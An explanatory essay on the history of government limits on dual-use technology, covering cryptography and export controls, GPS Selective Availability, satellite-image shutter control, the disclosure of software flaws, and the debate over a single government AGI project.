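According to Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets*, the NSA feared that public knowledge of cryptography would severely hamper its intelligence work. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that its members might break arms-export law by publishing on the subject. Hellman, a Stanford professor, consulted the university's lawyer and went ahead with presenting research at a conference that October. He presented two of his students' papers himself because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student if the government prosecuted.

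In spring 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications from inventors outside it. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device that generated a stream of digits for scrambling data. His patent acknowledged National Science Foundation funding, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, so one part of the government had helped pay for research that another part was trying to suppress. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, had designed a voice scrambler with three partners.

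Davida's university protested that the order violated academic freedom, and Nicolai took his case to the press and his senator. The government withdrew Davida's order that June and Nicolai's in October. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, wrote on behalf of the patent's applicants that they had not used the formal appeal process, and that the university administration had apparently got Davida's order lifted by other means.

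NSA staff had disagreed about whether to classify Nicolai's scrambler. According to an internal history quoted in a comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, neither the agency's researchers nor the staff who protected American communications wanted to classify it. Howard Rosenblum, who ran the communications-security side, noted that with so many similar systems already public, it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that collected intelligence obtained the secrecy order it wanted.

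The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. He warned publicly in 1979 that unrestrained discussion of cryptography would damage American intelligence. In 1981, a group of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes but could not require them. Some researchers took part for several years, and the field kept growing.

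### The NSA and the Data Encryption Standard

Meanwhile the NSA was helping to produce a cipher for civilians. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the US government, invited proposals for a cipher to protect computer data. IBM eventually supplied one, and the Bureau, having no cryptography experts of its own, asked the NSA to evaluate it. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks and other businesses around the world adopted it.

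Critics thought the DES key was too short. It has 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1, which allows 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 72 quadrillion, different keys. An attacker with no better method can try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine with a million chips could try every key in about a day and would cost around $20 million. This was too much for most criminals but easily within the NSA's budget.

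Critics were also suspicious of the S-boxes, eight tables that replace one group of bits with another and give the cipher much of its strength. One member of IBM's team recalled that the tables were sent to Washington and came back different, while another insisted that the NSA had dictated nothing. Neither IBM nor the NSA would publish the design rules, so people wondered whether the tables contained a hidden weakness.

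DES turned out to have a hidden strength against a new kind of attack, which Biham and Shamir published in 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key. DES scrambles each block of data in 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and a 15-round version faster than by trying every key. But Coppersmith calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that breaking the full cipher this way would take over a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker, all encrypted with the same key.

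Don Coppersmith, who had been on IBM's design team, revealed that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. An encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library cites the journalist Steven Levy as saying that the NSA asked IBM to keep the technique secret. Coppersmith said IBM did so because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it might harm national security.

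The NSA had therefore known of a serious attack for about sixteen years and let civilians use a cipher that could withstand it. This is the best evidence in the history of cryptography for trusting a secret agency. But the NSA also pressed for a shorter key, and by keeping the attack secret it left other designers to make mistakes that the agency could exploit. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, was very weak against the attack. In the 1970s the public could not tell whether the NSA was strengthening DES or weakening it, when in fact it was doing both.

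### Export limits, PGP and the Clipper chip

The 1990s dispute concerned encryption software, which ordinary people were starting to use over the internet. American export rules listed encryption with weapons, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 the government offered quick approval for certain products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape, whose web browser was then the most popular, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit "export-grade" version for everyone else. Many Americans also used the weaker version, because they had to prove where they lived to download the stronger one.

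In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 to show how weak DES had become. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, the time needed to try every key is the number of keys divided by 90 billion:

| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
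| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 120 billion billion years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after searching half the possible keys. The EFF machine won a public contest in July 1998 by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, had used about 120 ordinary workstations to break a Netscape message with 40-bit export-grade encryption in eight days.

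The export limit did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people encrypt email with public keys, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and legally rebuilt the program from it.

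Officials also tried to give the public strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. At the start of a call, the chip would send the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the key for the call and listen.

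Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in this scheme in 1994. A receiving device would work only if the block of data passed a 16-bit check, which a random block would pass about once in every 65,536 attempts. Blaze calculated that a user could find a false block in about 42 minutes and then use the strong cipher, while police who decoded the block would get nonsense. In any case, few customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt, and the chip failed commercially.

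British officials had similar ideas. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that before the 1997 election GCHQ pressed the government to outlaw public-key encryption unless it held everyone's private keys. GCHQ had not yet told the public that its own staff had invented the technique.

### *Bernstein v. United States* and the relaxation of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him that he needed a licence, as if he were exporting arms. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it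 set no firm deadline or clear standard for decisions and did not provide for a court to review refusals.

An appeal court agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. That September it withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never did because the government changed the rules first. A court dismissed the case in 2003, after the government had said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Lawyers who now argue that AI model weights are protected speech often start from *Bernstein*, but the withdrawn ruling is not binding precedent. Another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

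The government had been loosening its controls on encryption exports for several years. In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. New rules in January 2000 allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. The rules also allowed people to post source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's lawsuit and commercial pressure both contributed to these changes. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales, and foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere.

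### The cost in 2015

Many servers still accepted weak, export-grade ciphers fifteen years after the law had stopped requiring them. A browser and a website agree on which cipher to use when they connect, and engineers in the 1990s had included these ciphers as options so that American and foreign software could communicate.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, could alter the opening messages between browser and server so that the server offered an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys, because splitting a number into primes is far quicker than trying every possible key. Flawed browsers accepted the weak key, which they had not asked for. The attacker could find its primes in about seven hours for around $100 of rented computing, then read or change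 what passed between the user and the site. More than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

A second group described Logjam in May. It was a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman method, which also had a 512-bit export version. Many servers shared the same prime, so after about a week of calculations for that prime, an attacker could break each connection in roughly a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Browser makers fixed both problems quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack on a large scale. But the people at risk included Americans, whom the export limits were never meant to affect.

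### What became of the intelligence argument

The government defended all these controls by arguing that strong public encryption would deprive it of intelligence. It said the NSA would lose access to foreign communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation warned Congress that criminals and terrorists would be able to talk without fear of a wiretap. Much of the evidence was secret. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, accepted that wider encryption would make spying harder but concluded that its benefits outweighed the harm. It also thought the public could debate the policy adequately without the classified details.

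The harm to police wiretaps took a long time to appear. American court figures on encryption start with the year 2000 and show no case until 2012 in which it stopped investigators from reading or hearing what they had intercepted. Police have had much more trouble since then, especially with locked phones and encrypted messaging. No comparable figures exist for foreign intelligence.

Some of the officials most concerned changed their minds. The NSA came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, as *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes. According to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), Inman now thinks he should have worried less about academic cryptography and asked how soon the new systems could be available.

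Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme costing about $250 million a year that included secretly weakening commercial encryption products and standards. Suspicion fell on a random-number generator that the agency had promoted and American standards officials had approved in 2006. Researchers had shown that whoever chose its constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict its output. The standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014. This time, nobody has produced evidence that the NSA's changes were meant to protect the public.

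## Satellite navigation, satellite images and software flaws, 1978 to 2025

Officials could not keep control of public-key cryptography because outsiders could work it out for themselves. The US military had more control over the Global Positioning System (GPS), because it owned the satellites and could decide how accurate a signal each user received. The government had less control over satellite images, which American companies began to sell in the 1990s, and less still over software flaws, which anyone with enough skill can find. In all three cases, the government shared part of what it had and kept the rest, so they resemble selective access to AI more closely than the atomic bomb does.

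### GPS and Selective Availability

The Air Force launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can calculate its latitude, longitude and height and correct its cheap clock.

The designers of GPS planned a coarse signal for everyone and a precise one for the military. They expected the coarse signal to be accurate to about 100 metres, but in early tests it was accurate to 20 to 30 metres, which worried the Pentagon. The Pentagon decided to add a deliberate error. According to Aviation Today (2000), this was at first called "accuracy denial" and later Selective Availability.

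In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later President Reagan's administration announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The system's designers had always intended it to have a civilian signal. The promise did not cover accuracy, so the Pentagon could still degrade that signal.

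Selective Availability made the satellites' time signals wander. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 100 billionths made a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it was. Civilians could not quickly average out the error because it kept changing, but authorised receivers had the code to remove it. An official question-and-answer sheet, *GPS SA Event QAs*, put the horizontal error at around 100 metres, 95 per cent of the time.

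In March 1990 the Air Force switched on Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal meant to protect against enemy use. It switched the error off that September, as American troops gathered in the Gulf to fight Iraq. The Army had too few military receivers and had bought thousands of civilian ones, so the error would have misled its own soldiers. The United States therefore fought its first major war with GPS without this protection. The Air Force restored the error on 1 July 1991, after the war.

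Civilians soon learned to cancel the error with a technique called differential correction. Suppose engineers put a receiver at a lighthouse whose exact position they know. They calculate that a satellite is 21,000,000 metres away, but the receiver measures 21,000,040 from its signal. The lighthouse then broadcasts a correction, so that nearby ships subtract 40 metres from their own measurements for that satellite. It does the same for every other satellite in view and updates the corrections every few seconds because the error keeps changing. The method also removes natural errors, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so a ship using it could often find its position more accurately than a military receiver without it.

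The Coast Guard ran a GPS correction service for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was developing one for aircraft. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), a transportation official said his department was spending $100 million to $120 million that year on correction systems. The Defense Department was spending about $500 million a year on GPS itself. Only part of the correction money went on undoing the error the Pentagon had added to the signal, because aircraft sometimes need a position accurate to a metre or less, which GPS could not provide unaided. An enemy able to build a guided missile could probably also build or buy a differential receiver, which applies the corrections, so the error mostly inconvenienced people with simpler equipment.

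President Clinton promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, by 2006, with a yearly review from 2000. The Pentagon wanted a replacement first. In December 1998 Arthur Money, the assistant secretary responsible for communications and intelligence, asked the joint staff to plan the switch-off, and working groups from the armed services and intelligence agencies spent 14 months on it. They recommended the switch-off in February 2000, after tests showed that the military could block GPS in a limited area. Money told reporters that blocking it in a Balkan war, for example, would not affect people in Berlin or Athens. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that ending the error would have "minimal impact on national security". The Air Force turned it off that night, 1 May, and the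 accuracy of civilian receivers improved from 100 metres to 10 or 20 without new equipment.

Commercial use was also growing fast, and the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) forecast that the market would double in three years, from $8 billion to more than $16 billion. Officials denied that rival systems had influenced the decision, but the head of NASA flew to Edinburgh to announce it at a navigation conference the next day, and Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* says he had Europe particularly in mind. European governments were then considering their own system, Galileo, partly because they did not want to depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or switch off.

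European governments approved Galileo in 2002 anyway, and it began service in 2016. Russia rebuilt its Soviet-era system, GLONASS, and China completed BeiDou in 2020. All three also had military and industrial reasons to want their own satellites, so Selective Availability was not the only reason they built them. But turning it off did not prove that the United States would never turn it on again. The United States did not decide until September 2007 to buy new satellites without the feature. According to the US government's *Selective Availability* page, that decision removed a worry for civilian users worldwide.

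### Satellite images and shutter control

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that each dot in the picture covers. At 10 metres a large building fills a few dots, while at 1 metre cars are visible. American spy satellites could record much finer detail than this in the 1970s, but a secret presidential directive of 1978 limited civilian ones to 10 metres. France began selling 10-metre images in 1986 and the Soviet Union 5-metre ones in 1987, and Reagan dropped the American limit in 1988.

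Congress opened satellite imaging to private companies with the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. An American company needed a licence from the Commerce Department and had to operate its satellites in a way that preserved national security. It also had to offer any government the images it took of that government's own territory. By then Russian firms were selling images with 2-metre resolution, many of them from former spy satellites. American companies argued that they would lose the market unless they could sell sharper images, and in 1994 the Clinton administration agreed to license satellites with 1-metre resolution.

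In return, the administration reserved the right to order a company to stop photographing an area, or stop distributing the images, when national security or foreign policy required it. This power became known as shutter control. News organisations objected that it was a prior restraint on the press, as The Progressive had argued over its hydrogen-bomb article. The courts have never had to decide the question, because the government has never publicly used the power.

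It had a chance to do so in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan. Ikonos, owned by the American company Space Imaging, was the only commercial satellite providing 1-metre images. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied maps and satellite pictures to the military, instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's images of the area for about $1.9 million a month. Journalists and aid agencies could not buy new images to check reports of civilian deaths or plan relief. Critics called it "checkbook shutter control". The company was glad of the business and had no reason to sue, and the agency let the deal lapse after two months. The deal worked because Space Imaging was the only seller, whereas today officials would have to buy out or persuade dozens of companies in many countries.

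The US government continued to relax its resolution limits in response to foreign competition. For years American companies could not sell images sharper than 50 centimetres to most customers. In 2014 the Commerce Department lowered this limit to 25 centimetres, after the industry complained that foreign satellites were catching up. In 1996 Congress had barred American companies from selling images of Israel that were more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials set that limit at 2 metres and did not reduce it to 40 centimetres until 2020, although a European company was by then selling 50-centimetre images of the same places.

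In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote its licensing rules around the question of who else could supply the images:

| What a company's satellites can produce | What the government can require |
| --- | --- |
| Images much like those available from suppliers without an American licence, such as foreign companies | Only the basic conditions in the 1992 Act, with no shutter control |
| Images that only American-licensed companies can match | Shutter control in a crisis |
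| Images that nobody else sells | Shutter control and special temporary conditions, for three years at most |

The rules require officials to review a restriction when rivals catch up, and even a company with no rivals knows when the special conditions will end. In 2023 the department removed 39 such conditions from existing licences.

Licensing rules did not stop the US government from restricting Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images in March 2025. Ukrainian forces used such images to find Russian targets and plan drone strikes, and obtained many of those images through an online service that the US government paid for. After a public quarrel between President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, Washington paused military aid and intelligence sharing and suspended Ukrainian accounts on the service. The main supplier, the American company Maxar, confirmed that the government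 had made the decision. The government had suspended access to a service it paid for rather than using shutter control, so Maxar could keep taking and selling images.

The United States restored Ukraine's access to American satellite images within days, after Ukraine agreed on 11 March to an American proposal for a ceasefire. Ukraine had other suppliers, including a Finnish company with radar satellites, and France said that it was still providing intelligence. These sources could reduce the effect of the loss but could not immediately replace the American service. Nobody can say how much the suspension influenced Ukraine's decision, because Washington had also stopped weapons deliveries. The suspension showed other allies that an American president could cut off a service they relied on in wartime, without notice or a hearing.

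### How agencies decide whether to report a software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. The NSA and other agencies look for and buy zero-days to break into foreign computers. If the agencies report a flaw, the maker can fix it for everybody, including the people they were spying on. If they keep it secret, American hospitals and banks remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

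The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 to settle these conflicts. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the process works. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect them. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its members include the CIA and the military's Cyber Command, as well as the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State.

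If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret every year, or within one business day if officials learn that criminals or foreign spies are using it. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

Agencies mostly did not follow the process in its first few years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and did so internally. The public learned of the process in 2014, when officials denied a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects internet traffic. Under a revised charter of 2017, the board was to favour disclosure unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest"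 in using a flaw.

Some flaws never reach the board because agencies can exempt those they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. In 2016, the Federal Bureau of Investigation paid an outside company to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. Another exemption helps defenders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps researchers report flaws to software makers, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says that the board does not rule on these reports, so researchers need not fear that intelligence agencies will keep the flaws secret.

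### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. It let an attacker run a program on someone else's computer over a network, without the owner clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years, obtained valuable intelligence with it, and discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

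In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and a month later the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May hackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded about $300 to release them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in the NotPetya attack, which did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

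Most WannaCry victims could have avoided the attack by installing a Microsoft patch that had been available for two months. If the NSA had reported the flaw earlier, they would have had years to install it, though people who ignore updates might have ignored that one too. The clearest lesson of EternalBlue is that the NSA could not keep its own secret. It reported the flaw only once it knew that thieves had the tool, and they could then publish it before many users had installed the patch.

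### How often others find the same flaw

Apart from theft, the main danger in keeping a flaw secret is that someone else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-days. The flaws came from a company that the study called "Busby", which The Intercept (2017) says is a pseudonym. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or more. In a given year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them.

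At that rate, if an agency had 100 secret flaws, other people would find about six of them in the first year. If the rate held steady, they would find about a third in seven years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that, if the agencies' own flaws are similar, the public gains relatively little from prompt disclosure. But it also warns that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The researchers could also count only discoveries that became public, and a hostile intelligence service that found the same flaw would keep it secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the head of a company that sells zero-days says that in his experience they last closer to one year.

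Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. They measured how often different people reported the same flaw in widely used software. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for its Android phone system. In an earlier version, Herr and colleagues combined their rates with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile and suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the United States might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. This claim is much weaker than the percentages because nobody outside government knows the stockpile's size. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery so common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine their reasons more closely.

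The two studies measured different things. Google pays people to report flaws in Chrome and Android, so many people search the same code at the same time and often find the same mistakes. Professionals had turned Busby's flaws into working attacks and kept them secret, so that sample probably favours flaws that are hard to find. An intelligence agency's collection may be more like Busby's. The length of the period also matters, as Herr, Ablon and colleagues pointed out in a joint presentation, because a flaw is more likely to be rediscovered in a decade than in a month. Both sets of figures predate AI models that search for flaws, and Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change to deal with these models.

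Official figures are incomplete. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that agencies disclosed 39 software flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had kept secret in earlier years. It does not say how many flaws they kept, and the intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 the makers repaired. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true in 2023, they kept about four, not counting any that were exempt from review. The appendix was the first of its kind when it became public in early 2025, although Congress had asked for figures going back to 2018.

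### Why some limits held and others gave way

Officials could tell when the limits on GPS and satellite images had stopped working, because anyone could buy a differential receiver or a French satellite image. A company losing customers could show officials the foreign product and ask what the American limit was protecting. Nobody can point to similar evidence about a secret software flaw, so an agency may keep withholding one after a rival has found it, since neither has any reason to tell the other.

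Pressure from inside government also helped to lift the limit. The Transportation Department represented airlines and shipping, and the Commerce Department represented companies that sold receivers and images. Both had their own budgets and could argue with the Pentagon as equals. The flaws board also includes agencies that protect computers, but its members vote in secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, told Zero Day that the public does not know how often the agencies that attack computers outvote those that protect them. The NSA does both jobs, so some of the argument happens within one agency.

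A defined procedure helped these people. Clinton's 1996 directive set a deadline for ending Selective Availability on GPS, and the Pentagon's one condition was that it first have a way to block the signal locally. Once it had that, it had little reason left to object, and Selective Availability ended six years early. The process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws sets deadlines in days, but agencies ignored it for three years without penalty. It is still mostly policy rather than law, so a president can change it. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration might keep flaws secret by default and require a reason to disclose them. Some writers now want a similar process for AI models, and they would have to decide which parts to put into law.

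## The debate over a single government AI project, 2013 to 2026

Long before any government restricted a model, researchers began to ask whether having fewer AI developers would be safer. The boldest proposal is a single project, one state-led or state-controlled effort that replaces competing frontier developers in a country or alliance. Supporters want to end a dangerous race between companies and protect the technology from theft. Opponents expect a single project to alarm rival states and give too much power to whoever runs it.

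### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can work faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters. When it is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.
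- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI.

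In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and both teams start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, a gain of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, a loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005 and the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time.

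For two or more teams, the formula for the safety level is *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster would be 80 per cent. A lone team gains nothing by hurrying, so by the same reasoning it would choose complete safety.

The risk in this model can also be reduced without merging teams. Two teams choose complete safety if enmity falls to 0.5 or *µ* rises to 2. A merger doesn't reduce the risk if it makes the remaining teams hostile enough. The formula gives a 50 per cent risk both for four teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with an enmity of 1. A country that merged its companies to beat a foreign rival might likewise reduce the number of teams but increase the enmity between them.

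Teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or both know each other's as well. In one case, adding teams lowers the risk. If teams know only their own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this version and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

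Fewer teams usually look safer because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that only the winner's precautions matter. It also leaves out how rivals might respond to a merger, such as by speeding up, stealing the winner's work or attacking the winner. The only danger it measures is an accident, so a team that built a safe AI and used it to rule everyone else would count as a success.

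### The proposal for an American project

Much of the later debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government project to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence".

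Aschenbrenner gave two main reasons. He thought superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, so the United States could not let China get it first. He also thought AI companies were too easy to steal from. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his warning that the companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders cannot easily check the prediction because thieves and victims both have little reason to announce a theft.

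Supporters often also argue that a large lead over rivals would improve safety, because the leading country could pause to test its systems before making them more powerful. With a narrow lead, it would be under pressure to continue.

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Commission emphasised partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy, according to *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*.

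*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) made the argument about theft more strongly, claiming that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. It also acknowledged that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

### The race at home and with China

In December 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined these arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which they called a rough research note. They agreed that merging Western developers would reduce racing between them, though teams inside one project might still compete. But they argued that regulation could also restrain separate companies, and that competition sometimes improves safety. Companies look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

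The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling its computing power might extend the United States' lead and give it more time to be careful later. But a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and might produce fewer new ideas than competing companies. China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. American politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause, even with a long lead.

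In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise a race to superintelligence while accepting, for the sake of argument, its supporters' assumptions that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. To be decisive, they reason, the advantage would have to arrive before rivals could catch up and defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. But China and Russia would then have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. A sudden jump would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it.

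They conclude that each government should prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with made-up scores, with the American score first here:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table has the 0s and 2s the other way round, which contradicts their explanation, so this version follows the explanation.)

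In this trust dilemma, each country does best by copying the other. If China holds back, the United States scores 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A promise to hold back therefore works if each side can check that the other is keeping it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, so such promises would do little to prevent a race.

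The result depends on how leaders judge the dangers. Katzke and Futerman give another example, in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. The leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, so they would choose to race. But if inspections persuaded them that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent, they would do better to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

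Concern about racing favours a single project if competition between Western companies is the main danger and regulation cannot restrain it, but counts against one if a merger would make China race harder. Hadshar and Davidson expect it would, but concede they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete.

### Theft and sabotage

A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into and more money to spend on each. It could also use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps sooner. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

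Hadshar and Davidson think better security would probably prevent theft by criminals and small states. China might still succeed, because it has far more resources and a single project would give it a stronger motive. The US government could also provide security for several companies, or require it of them. A single project has a clear advantage only if the government cannot do that well enough. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they say they are not security experts.

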